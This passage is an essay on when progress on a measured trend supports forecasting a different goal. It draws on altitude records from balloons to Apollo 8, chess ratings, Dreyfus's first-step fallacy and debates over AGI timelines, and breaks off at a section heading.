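# When progress on one measure supports a forecast of a different goal: cases from flight, spaceflight and AI

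## What a forecast from a measured trend assumes

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a curve fitted to past values of some measured quantity, the metric. People have used it to forecast populations, oil output, aircraft speed and, lately, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI). Often the forecaster cares less about the metric than about a goal, a capability or event that the metric seems to lead up to. For example, a forecaster might argue that a machine as intelligent as a person must be near because computing power keeps rising. Critics of that step object that steady progress on a metric may never reach the goal, just as climbing a tree brings a person closer to the moon but cannot get them there.

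The human altitude record was 11 kilometres in 1923, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022). In 1935 it was 22 kilometres, set by a helium balloon. The crew of Apollo 8, who flew to the moon in 1968, got about 377,000 kilometres from Earth, which is a little over fourteen doublings from 22 kilometres. A forecaster in 1935 who assumed that the record would keep doubling every twelve years would have expected people to reach that distance early in the 2100s. One who assumed that it would keep rising by 11 kilometres every twelve years would have expected a wait of some 400,000 years. Neither could have learned from the two measurements that a balloon needs air to float and so cannot reach the moon.

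A forecast from a measured trend rests on two claims, either of which can be true while the other is false. The first is that the metric will keep rising and reach a certain value by a certain date. The second, the linking assumption, is that once the metric reaches that value, the goal has been reached or soon will be.

A forecast can fail because the trend stops, even when the measure is correctly linked to the goal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how the aircraft speed record climbed through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because the last technology had reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one. A forecast of one-hour flights between London and New York, roughly 5,600 kilometres apart, would have been right about how journey time depends on speed, but the record never reached the speed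 required.

In chess, by contrast, the metric rose but general intelligence did not follow. Early in the history of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, since the only chess players they knew were people. Chess programs became strong by searching through possible moves, which, as Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* points out, had very little to do with general intelligence.

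The two claims combine in a simple way:

P(goal) = P(metric gets there) × P(goal, if it does) + P(metric falls short) × P(goal anyway)

Someone might be 80 per cent sure of the curve, give even odds that the goal will be reached if the metric follows it, and allow a 10 per cent chance that the goal will be reached even if the metric falls short. They should then put the probability of the goal at 0.40 + 0.02, or 42 per cent. Better data on the curve can raise this to at most 50 per cent. The chance of reaching the goal without the metric deserves more attention than it usually gets, because goals do get reached by unexpected routes. Second Thoughts gives the example of GPT-4, a language model that did well on an advanced school biology exam when most people would have said that the exam required substantial reasoning.

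### The shapes of growth

How far ahead a trend can be extended depends heavily on which curve the forecaster fits to the data. Four types of curve cover most cases. In the formulas below, y is the metric, t is time, and a is the value of y at time zero.

| Growth | Formula | Time to double | Straight line when plotted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | lengthens as y grows | y against time |
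| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/D) | always D | log y against time |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(T − t) | half the time left until T | 1/y against time |
| S-shaped (logistic) | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | about 0.69/k at first, then longer | log(y/(L − y)) against time |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time D is constant. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as tall as the gap from 10 to 100. A quantity y that doubles every D years therefore climbs by the same height every D years, and its plot is a straight line. If a is the value at t = 0, then log y = log a + (t/D) log 2, and the line has slope (log 2)/D. Forecasters like logarithmic charts because they can extend a straight line with a ruler.

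A hyperbola eventually grows faster than any exponential. Its doubling time shrinks, and its value becomes infinite at a fixed date, T. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning almost two thousand years. They reasoned that people who can communicate form coalitions against nature, so a larger population has a higher percentage growth rate. The curve fitted closely, with a typical error of about 7 per cent, and put T at late 2026, give or take five and a half years. In 1960 the population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied a doubling time of five years in 2016 and half a year at the end of 2025.

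The date has now passed, with the population a little over 8 billion. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula's projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. From about 1800 to 2000 the points follow a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after that they depart from it. People had begun choosing to have fewer children, and the formula had no term for that. Von Foerster and his co-authors did make their forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and they urged smaller families. They also reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond the last observation, but the formula failed within the next seventy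 years despite closely fitting the previous two millennia.

### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

Nothing physical grows exponentially forever. The logistic curve is the standard formula for growth that slows toward a ceiling L. Under exponential growth, the yearly increase is k times y. Logistic growth multiplies that increase by (1 − y/L), which is nearly 1 while y is tiny compared with L, so the two rules are practically the same in that range. The yearly increase is largest at the midpoint m, where y is half of L, and shrinks after that.

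The numbers below follow one exponential and two S-curves. All three start at 1 and initially double about once a year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

At year 6 the lowest S-curve is only 6 per cent below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide, but by year 15 the exponential is 34 times as high as the curve. Even if the measurements up to year 6 were perfect, an exponential that doubles every 1.015 years would be within 3 per cent of every value on the curve up to that point.

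In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why a better fitting method does not help much. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate k but very little about the ceiling L, while data from after the midpoint contain a lot about L and very little about k. They also construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect observations from the shared exponential stretch would not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

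Real epidemics behave the same way. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) compared several growth curves on Chinese case counts. For Shanghai, none of the curves gave a reliable forecast from data that ended before 31 January 2020, when growth there began to slow.

Fitted S-curves consistently flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure permits, and noisier data make this worse, according to *Forecasting* (2020), so it is not always safe to assume that a trend will bend soon. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling drift toward twice the current value, and they suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect growth to stop quickly. They give the example of oil, where forecasters have announced an imminent peak in world production for decades while production went on rising. Astral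 Codex Ten adds the example of solar power, where one yearly series of forecasts repeatedly predicted that installation would level off, but it kept growing at its old rate.

Knowledge from outside the curve helps in estimating where it will level off. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and an engineer can work out roughly where a type of engine will reach its limit. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from before the midpoint of an S-curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they already knew it, though individual estimates could be much further off.

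### Where the goal lies in relation to the metric

All of that concerns the first claim, about the curve. A forecast relies more or less heavily on the linking assumption, depending on how the goal relates to the metric.

Sometimes the goal is a particular value of the metric itself. For example, the goal of getting a person 377,000 kilometres from Earth is met by definition when the altitude record reaches that distance. The forecaster can then be wrong only about how the record will change over time.

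Altitude is necessary for landing on the moon and coming home alive, but it is far from sufficient, since the crew also needs a craft that can land, take off again and survive re-entry. A goal with several requirements can be met only once the last of them is met, so a trend in one requirement gives only the earliest possible date. Forecasters could easily correct for this if they knew all the requirements in advance, but often they don't. Second Thoughts describes this problem in self-driving cars. Engineers had to get a car to stay in its lane before they could learn about windblown rubbish, and had to cope with rubbish before the cars covered enough miles to encounter fire crews. Sixteen years after a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles, the cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but, in the essay's judgement, were still not ready for general use.

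Other goals are not on the metric's scale at all. Second Thoughts compares this to tennis and cycling: no matter how many major tournaments a tennis player wins, the wins give no reason to expect a victory in the Tour de France.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives precise terms for this last case in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Suppose someone knows the value of a function at the points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) and wants to estimate it elsewhere. Estimating the value at (2.5, 0), between known points, is interpolation. Estimating it at (10, 0), beyond the known points but on the same line, is extrapolation. Estimating it at (10, 5), which is off the line, is what Ord calls hyperpolation. In general, interpolation covers every weighted average of the known points, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Extrapolation also allows weights outside that range, as long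 as they still add up to 1. Hyperpolation covers the points that no such weighting can reach, such as (10, 5) here, because any weighting of points whose second coordinate is 0 gives another point whose second coordinate is 0.

Suppose a forecaster has three data points, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with values 1, 2 and 3. The formulas f = x and f = x − 3y both fit them perfectly, and both give 10 at (10, 0), but at (10, 5) the first gives 10 and the second gives −5. If x is the date and y is how much background knowledge a job requires, then a long record of AI scores on jobs that require none contains only points where y = 0. Another year of such scores would not help the forecaster choose between the formulas.

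Ord thinks hyperpolation can sometimes work. A lamp near a wall throws a patch of light bounded by a hyperbola, and a person who sees only the patch can infer the whole cone of light in the room. The inference works because the cone is simpler than the slice of it that falls on the wall. Neither hyperpolation nor extrapolation has a unique answer, so people narrow the options by preferring simple or smooth functions or by drawing on what they already know. Ord's warning that the omitted variable must have stayed constant throughout the data applies to many forecasts. If budgets rose along with the metric, some or all of the apparent trend over time may have been a trend in spending. He also notes that one or two steps in a new direction may be enough to extrapolate from.

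If a goal is off the trend line, the metric cannot show when it will arrive, so it cannot show that the goal is far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* rightly argues that needing a new paradigm would not necessarily make artificial general intelligence (AGI) remote. The essay is answering the argument that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and must be far away. How far away it is depends on how large a departure it requires, and the essay's list of landmark discoveries includes some only a few years apart, in 2017, 2022 and 2024.

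Nobody can check the linking assumption against a field's own history before the field reaches the goal. Unless the link is true by definition or by arithmetic, it has to come from a theory of how the thing works or from another field where the outcome is already known. An argument that borrows the link from another field is an analogy. It carries over the relation between early progress and the final goal, whereas an extrapolation continues a metric's own past. Second Thoughts takes from driverless cars and cancer research the lesson that each success uncovers more of the problem, and applies it to AGI without fitting a curve to AI scores.

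Whether the history of automated driving is a good guide to AGI depends on whether AGI resembles driving in the respect that caused the delay there. Philosophers' theories of analogical argument can help with that question, but a longer run of AI scores would do little to answer it. Forecasters could also draw on other histories, such as that of the altitude record, which reached the moon more than a century before the date projected from the balloonists' doubling curve.

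## The argument that climbing a tree is not progress toward the moon

In 1963 the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened an anthology of AI research by describing intelligence as a continuum, an idea they took from Paul Armer, one of the contributors. They placed the programs of the day at the low end, with human intelligence a milestone further along. They saw no reason to think that researchers would never reach it, since nobody had produced evidence, an argument or a theorem showing an insurmountable hurdle. Armer, more cautiously, wrote that machines might have an upper limit but that there was no sign it was close to what they could already do.

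In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted both passages and compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and, after that success, spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold. He rewrote Feigenbaum and Feldman's paragraph in the voice of a fifteenth-century alchemist, with the philosopher's stone as the milestone, and it was just as persuasive. Nobody in the fifteenth century could have proved that the stone did not exist. Near the end, Dreyfus described a man so hypnotised by the moon that he keeps inching up the last branches of a tree and resents anyone who shakes the tree and tells him to come down.

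Dreyfus also explained why he thought AI researchers were climbing a tree to reach the moon. He replaced the single continuum with four areas of intelligent activity, which differ in how much they depend on context and in whether anyone can state their rules in full.

| Area | Examples | Programs that Dreyfus thought suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Decision trees and list searches |
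| Non-formal | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, theorems in mathematics that a mechanical procedure can settle | Exact procedures or limited search |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, theorems in mathematics that no such procedure can settle | Search guided by rules of thumb, with little success |

His case centred on non-formal activity. A word's meaning depends on its context, which in turn depends on the meanings of the words in it. People cope by leaving each meaning a little vague until they need it to be more precise. He argued that a digital computer works only with exact symbols, so its program could not settle any meaning without first settling the others, and would go round in a circle. He thought chess programs would eventually run into the same problem. Whether a piece is in danger depends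 on who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is possible, and a program can judge those things only by working out which pieces are in danger.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus saw the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties throughout AI, and he thought machine translation was the best example. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary, which translated a text by replacing each word or part of a word in turn. Enthusiasts expected high-quality automatic translation to follow, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the research. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly and concluded that a working system was close, but that these were the simplest problems and the few that remained were very hard.

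In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) writes that Bar-Hillel also coined the term "first-step fallacy". Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's 2012 definition of it as the claim that AI researchers have been inching along a continuum since their first programs, with AI at the end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus credited his brother Stuart, an engineer, with the best-known illustration, which compares this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

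Bar-Hillel's complaint in 1960 was milder than Dreyfus's. If the remaining problems are only harder than the solved ones, researchers have the right approach but have underestimated how much work is left. Dreyfus thought the approach itself was wrong. The number of solved problems would rise in either case, so it doesn't help decide between the two views.

*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the tree with Mount Everest, whose summit is about 0.002 per cent of the way to the moon. A reader replied that, logistics aside, the summit would be a great place to launch a rocket because the air is thinner and gravity slightly weaker. The reply was a joke, but work that cannot reach a goal by itself can still help people who take another route.

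Mitchell gives three later examples of supposed first steps. Commentators hailed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as the start of an AI revolution. IBM described its Watson system as a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, won praise as a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks that people who make such claims overlook the problem of common sense. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess, while GPT-3's successors, which share its basic design, write software and prove theorems. In 2021 a critic could have accused admirers of either system of the first-step fallacy, but this would not have helped a forecaster guess which of the two would lead further.

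### What an early success is worth

Set out in steps, Dreyfus's argument looks like this:

1. Programs have done well at tasks with fixed rules, where context does not matter.
2. They did well because their methods exploit those features.
3. Human intelligence includes tasks that lack those features, such as understanding a conversation.
4. So success at the rule-bound tasks is no evidence that the same research will end in human-level intelligence.
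5. Digital computers cannot do the other tasks by any method, because they handle only exact, discrete symbols.
6. So human-level intelligence needs a different kind of machine, and present research is not getting closer to it.

A reader can accept the argument through step 4 and reject the rest. Step 4 is the weak conclusion, that early success is no evidence of final success. The strong conclusion in step 6, that the goal is far off or needs other methods, depends on step 5.

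Even the weak conclusion needs some trimming. Suppose that a method which can reach the goal is certain to manage the first step, and that a dead-end method manages it with probability q. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the first step = odds before × 1/q

People can climb trees whether or not trees reach the moon, so q, the probability that a dead-end method would produce the success, is 1, and the climb is no evidence that the method will work. If q is 0.9, a success raises a 50 per cent probability to 53 per cent. If q is 0.2, it raises it to 83 per cent. An early success is therefore stronger evidence when a dead-end method would have been unlikely to produce it. Almost any approach to translation could have produced a mechanical dictionary, so Bar-Hillel was right to discount it.

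Since q cannot be more than 1, a first success never lowers the odds. Arguing that the goal is remote requires a separate reason, and pointing out the first-step fallacy does not supply one. Dreyfus gave two reasons, that AI research had stagnated and that digital computers were the wrong sort of machine.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus taught philosophy, attacked both. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is bad-tempered. Papert writes that his maiden Aunt Agatha holds the same conclusions as Dreyfus and expresses them just as well. But he usefully separates three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have a limit in principle, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs could already do.

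Papert thought the claim that there is a limit in principle was either vague or harmless. Neither a computer nor a person can draw a round square, for example. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless they also know where it is, and Papert thought Dreyfus got into the worst trouble when he tried to be specific.

Papert thought Dreyfus had mistaken AI's maturity for stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes. By the 1960s specialists were solving the problems of supersonic airliners, and most of them could not have built an aeroplane. AI had likewise moved from small complete programs to technical problems whose solutions an outsider would not notice. Dreyfus had also relied almost entirely on early papers reprinted in anthologies.

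Dreyfus's claim that the limit was near rested on the failures of particular programs. Papert objected that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure could work, and that he never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. These objections have held up better than the rest of the memo, as the history of chess shows.

Papert also says that anyone who watched the machines perform could see steady progress. That is a fair answer to the charge of stagnation, but it does not address the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus could have granted that the programs improved every year and still denied that they were getting closer to human intelligence.

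### Chess

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that a digital computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He and Allen Newell published the forecast in 1958. The chess program they wrote with J. C. Shaw played legal but poor moves, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus recounted this in 1965 and added that no program could yet play even amateur chess, with only two years left before Simon's deadline.

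Dreyfus was right that Simon would miss the deadline, but wrong to think that chess programs were near their limit. A program beat him while his paper was still in press, as Papert reported.

The program was MIT's Mac Hack, which earned a tournament rating of about 1,400 in 1967, the level of a modest club player. In 1983 a program named Belle reached about 2,250, a master's rating. A straight line through the two ratings rises about 53 points a year and reaches 2,800, roughly the rating of the world champion Garry Kasparov, in 1993. Deep Blue beat Kasparov over six games in May 1997. A forecaster who extended that line in 1983 would therefore have been off by about four years, while Simon, who had no ratings to go on, was off by thirty. The 1983 forecast would hardly have needed a linking assumption, because playing as well as the champion is a high value on the same rating scale.

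Dreyfus had correctly identified the difficulty. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves a program looks ahead, so he thought a strong program would have to discard most of them, and that only a human feel for the position could show which ones. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned by hand with help from grandmasters. Its judgement of any single position was crude, as Dreyfus said a computer's would have to be, but it searched so many positions that crude judgement was enough. Dreyfus had a clue that this could work, since he remarks in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without rules of thumb, those without had done as well or better.

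Dreyfus was much more accurate than Simon about what a chess victory would mean for the rest of AI. In the same 1957 talk, Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a visible future they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Deep Blue's scoring formula measured things like pawn structure and king safety, which are no help in translating a sentence or playing go, a game Dreyfus had listed beside chess. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best go players in 2016, still searched ahead, but it had learned to judge positions with neural networks, large webs of simple connected units that developers train on data.

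The chess ratings were therefore good for forecasting chess but poor for forecasting anything else, as someone who accepted step 4 and rejected step 5 would have expected.

### Translation, mathematics and Shannon's remark

Translation is a harder test of Dreyfus's argument than chess, because he listed no type of program that could do it. Word-by-word conversion did turn out to be a dead end. But Mitchell, who is no optimist about AI, includes machine translation among the major advances of deep learning, which uses digital computers to train and run neural networks with many layers and took off around 2010. She writes that translating between hundreds of languages has proved relatively easy for machines.

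Simon had also forecast that by 1967 a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, but this took longer. When Dreyfus was writing, the best candidate was a proof by Herbert Gelernter's program that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby hailed it as a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians attribute it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Gelernter had also predicted interesting machine-made theorems in number theory by 1963, but none had appeared.

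In 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI researchers had told him of a proof by one of the company's internal models. The proof is meant to show that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in a finite time even when the force on the fluid is smooth. If the proof is correct, it resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a LessWrong thread updated since 2024, includes Buckmaster's account. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the same problem with the help of the AI systems Claude and Codex. They had already released proofs of related results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

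If the model's proof holds up, Simon's forecast about the theorem has come true, nearly sixty years late. Dreyfus grouped open-ended mathematics like this with chess, as an area where he expected digital computers to have little success, so the limit he set would then be wrong for mathematics too. But he also said that such work takes intuition as well as calculation, and today's models are not the rule-following programs he studied.

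How much credit Dreyfus deserves for that depends on a remark he quoted with approval from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon thought that efficient machines for translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer. Its individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions, and it would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" rather than long sequences of operations on ten-digit numbers. This describes a neural network remarkably well. The function of a single unit in a large language model is seldom easy to state, and the model represents words with related meanings in similar ways. But the chips that run the model only do arithmetic on numbers with a fixed number of digits.

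Shannon was talking about how a computer is organised. Dreyfus took him to mean that no discrete machine can cope with ambiguity, which is a different claim, and Papert had an answer to it in 1968. A symbol can be perfectly definite as a symbol, Papert pointed out, and still have many degrees of indeterminacy as a number. A language model can carry two senses of the word "bank" as a set of exact numbers and shift the weight between them as it processes the rest of the sentence. It does not have to settle every word before it can settle any, so it avoids the circle that Dreyfus thought no digital computer could escape. (Papert did not foresee where this would lead. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky published a book showing how few kinds of problem an early neural network, the perceptron, could solve.)

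Dreyfus later described his target more narrowly. In 1988 he and his brother distinguished a school of AI that used logic and manipulated symbols from one that used statistics and modelled itself on the brain (Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1988). In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he wrote of the dying dream of a digital computer "programmed with rules and facts". If that was the target, neural networks largely vindicate him, because researchers achieved translation only once they stopped writing the rules by hand. But in 1965 he wrote that machines able to do non-formal tasks could not be digital computers, and that nobody could work directly toward building them until another kind of machine came along. Neural networks refute that earlier claim, which he used to argue that the boundary was near.

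### Aeroplanes and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, an essay from about 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a version of the argument that does not rely on the claim of stagnation. He compares AI research from 1956 onward to flying in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the arrival of an engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects current AI to change the world in ways that are just as hard to guess. But he compares human-level intelligence to reaching the moon. A hundred years of better aeroplanes would not get anyone there, because that requires rockets, which share some technology with aeroplanes but work on different principles.

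Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the gravity well is. For planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. If the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit, and if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be able to. Two hundred years ago, no one knew enough about chemistry and gravity to work out whether a chemical rocket could reach the moon, and he thinks we are equally ignorant today about what human-level intelligence requires.

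From this Brooks concludes that human-level AI will be out of reach for a "long, long time", though he cannot say how long. That does not follow, because if nobody knows how much work remains, there could be little left. Even in the history he borrows, only 66 years separated the first powered flight from the first moon landing. Brooks acknowledges that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them, so the analogy explains his view but adds little evidence for it. He still needs a separate argument that deep learning is like an aeroplane and not an early rocket.

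One of his readers points out another difference. There may be many useful systems between present AI and human-level AI, each doing part of what a mind does, whereas there is only empty space between the Earth and the moon. The reader compares this to organic chemistry, where chemists gradually learned to make the molecules of living things, which people once believed required a vital force. The reader admits that useful intermediate systems can tempt researchers to keep extending approaches that won't reach human-level AI, but says some of these systems may turn out to be components of one that does.

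### How long a new paradigm might take

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, tries to estimate how long AI would take to find a new paradigm if Brooks is right that it needs one. It treats AI designs as an evolutionary tree and compares designs by how recent a common ancestor AGI would share with today's language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, expects it to combine deep learning with something else. On either view, the missing discovery might be about as large as the transformer, the 2017 design behind language models, or perhaps as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010.

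The essay then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases where one knows nothing except how long something has lasted so far. A companion essay on Astral Codex Ten explains it with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, a visitor might reasonably expect another eruption soon, but not if the sign says 100,000 years. The median guess for the remaining wait is the time that has already passed. If a years have gone by since the last discovery of a given size, the chance that the next one comes within s years is

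P = s/(a + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine more years, and the chance of getting it within three is 3/12, or 25 per cent. For a discovery on the scale of deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance that it takes about five years or less. According to the essay, people who expect language models to become AGI by themselves think it will happen about that soon.

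These figures depend heavily on which ancestor the forecaster picks. If AGI needs something as basic as the neural network, which dates from the 1950s, a is about 70 and the wait for a 25 per cent chance rises to about 23 years. The essay excludes this possibility because the brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since artificial networks, as Mitchell says, are only loosely inspired by the brain.

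A more serious problem is that the formula gives the chance of any sufficiently important discovery, but AGI needs one that supplies what is missing. If only half of the advances as important as the transformer would do that, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and supplies what is missing is about 12 per cent.

The essay also makes an argument that does not depend on Lindy's law. Laboratories have little reason to risk trying a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If that stops, they will try alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and they will have the computing power to train a promising one at full size immediately. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and scaling up took most of that time. Progress should therefore resume from about where it stopped and continue at about the same rate. This is plausible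 as far as money and chips are concerned, but the essay's only evidence that one of the existing ideas will work is that new paradigms have turned up before.

*Foom & Doom 1*, another essay about AI forecasts, shares Brooks's premise but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It argues that AGI will come from an undiscovered paradigm with a fairly simple core, and cites the human brain as proof that such a paradigm can exist. It also suggests that training such a system would take very little computing power compared with language models. If so, the people improving language models might get little warning of AGI.

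Anyone who expects a long wait would have a stronger case if they named the missing piece and explained why it is hard to find. In the comments on *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, some readers of Astral Codex Ten suggest that the missing piece is continual learning. Today's models don't update their internal settings after release, and these readers doubt that more of the usual training can turn a system that began by imitating text into one that keeps learning on the job. Another reader thinks the obstacle is mostly economic, since a company that trains a new model every couple of months gains little from teaching the old one. Engineers could settle that disagreement by trying to build a model that keeps learning after release.

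## Altitude records from balloons to Apollo 8

Brooks used aeroplanes and rockets to make a point about AI. Human altitude records are a useful test of extrapolation because reaching the moon's distance is itself an altitude record, so forecasting it requires no assumption linking the measure to a different goal.

AI Impacts keeps two lists of altitude records. One covers the greatest heights people have reached, measured from sea level, so mountaineers count. The other, *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), covers any object people have sent up, from thrown rocks to space probes, measured from the launch site. AI Impacts did not thoroughly verify either list, and it warns that the list of objects is especially likely to have gaps because its researchers could look up only the kinds of object they thought of.

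### The records

Incan climbers carried three children to the summit of Llullaillaco, a 6,739-metre volcano in the Andes, around the year 1500. Nobody is known to have gone higher until two balloonists reached 7,280 metres in 1803. Balloons held the human altitude record for most of the time up to the Second World War. The record reached 22 kilometres in 1935 and stayed there for sixteen years. From 1951, rocket aircraft released from bombers in flight raised it from 24 kilometres to 51. They set the last of those records on 30 March 1961, and two weeks later Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at up to 327 kilometres. Three more spaceflights raised the record to 336 kilometres in 1964, 475 in 1965 and, with Gemini 11, 1,369 in 1966. Apollo 8 reached 377,349 kilometres in December 1968.

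Shells and rockets went much higher than people did. In 1918 the Paris gun, a German cannon, fired shells to an altitude of 42 kilometres. The V-2, a German rocket weapon, reached 85 kilometres in 1942 and 175 in 1944. In February 1949 a small rocket that American engineers had mounted on a captured V-2 reached 393 kilometres.

The altitude record for objects probably passed the moon's distance in October 1957, eleven years before any person travelled that far. *The First Shots Into Interplanetary Space*, the physicist Fritz Zwicky's account of the experiment, describes how a research rocket carried three shaped charges, which are explosives packed behind a metal cone so that the blast ejects the metal in a fast jet. The charges went off at a height of about 85 kilometres. Zwicky calculated from photographs that the brighter jet was moving at 15 kilometres a second or more, well above the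 11.2 needed to escape from the Earth. Nobody could track the small metal pellets, but AI Impacts estimates that they were 864,000 kilometres away a day later. The experiment did not help people get there, and Zwicky did not claim that it had. His published programme was to throw a little matter into space, then a bit more, then a shipload of instruments, "and then ourselves".

### Measuring the jumps

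AI Impacts calls a jump in a record a discontinuity, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now stands at 800, it has risen 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

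Where the earlier trend was exponential, the same calculation uses doublings. Rocket aircraft had doubled the human altitude record about every 8.8 years. Gagarin's flight multiplied it by 6.3, which is 2.66 doublings, or 23 years of progress at that rate. The previous record was only two weeks old, so the earlier trend accounts for almost none of the increase.

| Year | Record | Altitude (km) | Discontinuity (years) |
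|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 | 1,032 |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.3 | 1,693 |
| 1918 | Paris gun | 42 | 227 |
| 1942 | V-2 | 85 | 120 |
| 1944 | V-2 | 175 | 11 |
| 1957 | Pellets, after one day | 864,000 | 35 |
| 1961 | Gagarin (human record) | 327 | 23 |
| 1968 | Apollo 8 (human record) | 377,349 | 5 |

The figures for early balloons are very large mainly because earlier progress was so slow. AI Impacts' best guess is that debris from a gunpowder store that exploded in 1280 set the previous record, perhaps rising 2.5 kilometres.

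The figure of 227 years for the Paris gun may be too high. AI Impacts concedes that it could have missed gradual progress between 1893 and 1918, and some progress did occur. Balloons carrying instruments reached about 15 kilometres in 1893, but the American physicist Goddard (1919), in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, put their limit at about 20 miles (32 kilometres).

Apollo 8 multiplied the human altitude record by 276 but was only five years ahead of the previous trend, because the three flights before it had been doubling the record about once a year. Including Gagarin's flight with those three makes the earlier trend much flatter and increases the jump to 19 years. Because the estimate depends so much on which flights are included, AI Impacts does not count Apollo 8 as a robust discontinuity, meaning a clear break from an established trend. The 23-year jump for Gagarin's flight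 is open to similar doubt. The last two records before it were both set by the X-15, a new rocket aircraft that was improving faster than its predecessors, and measured against the X-15 records alone, the jump is about five years. Altitude records are also not typical of technological trends, since AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

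### Forecasting the moon from three baselines

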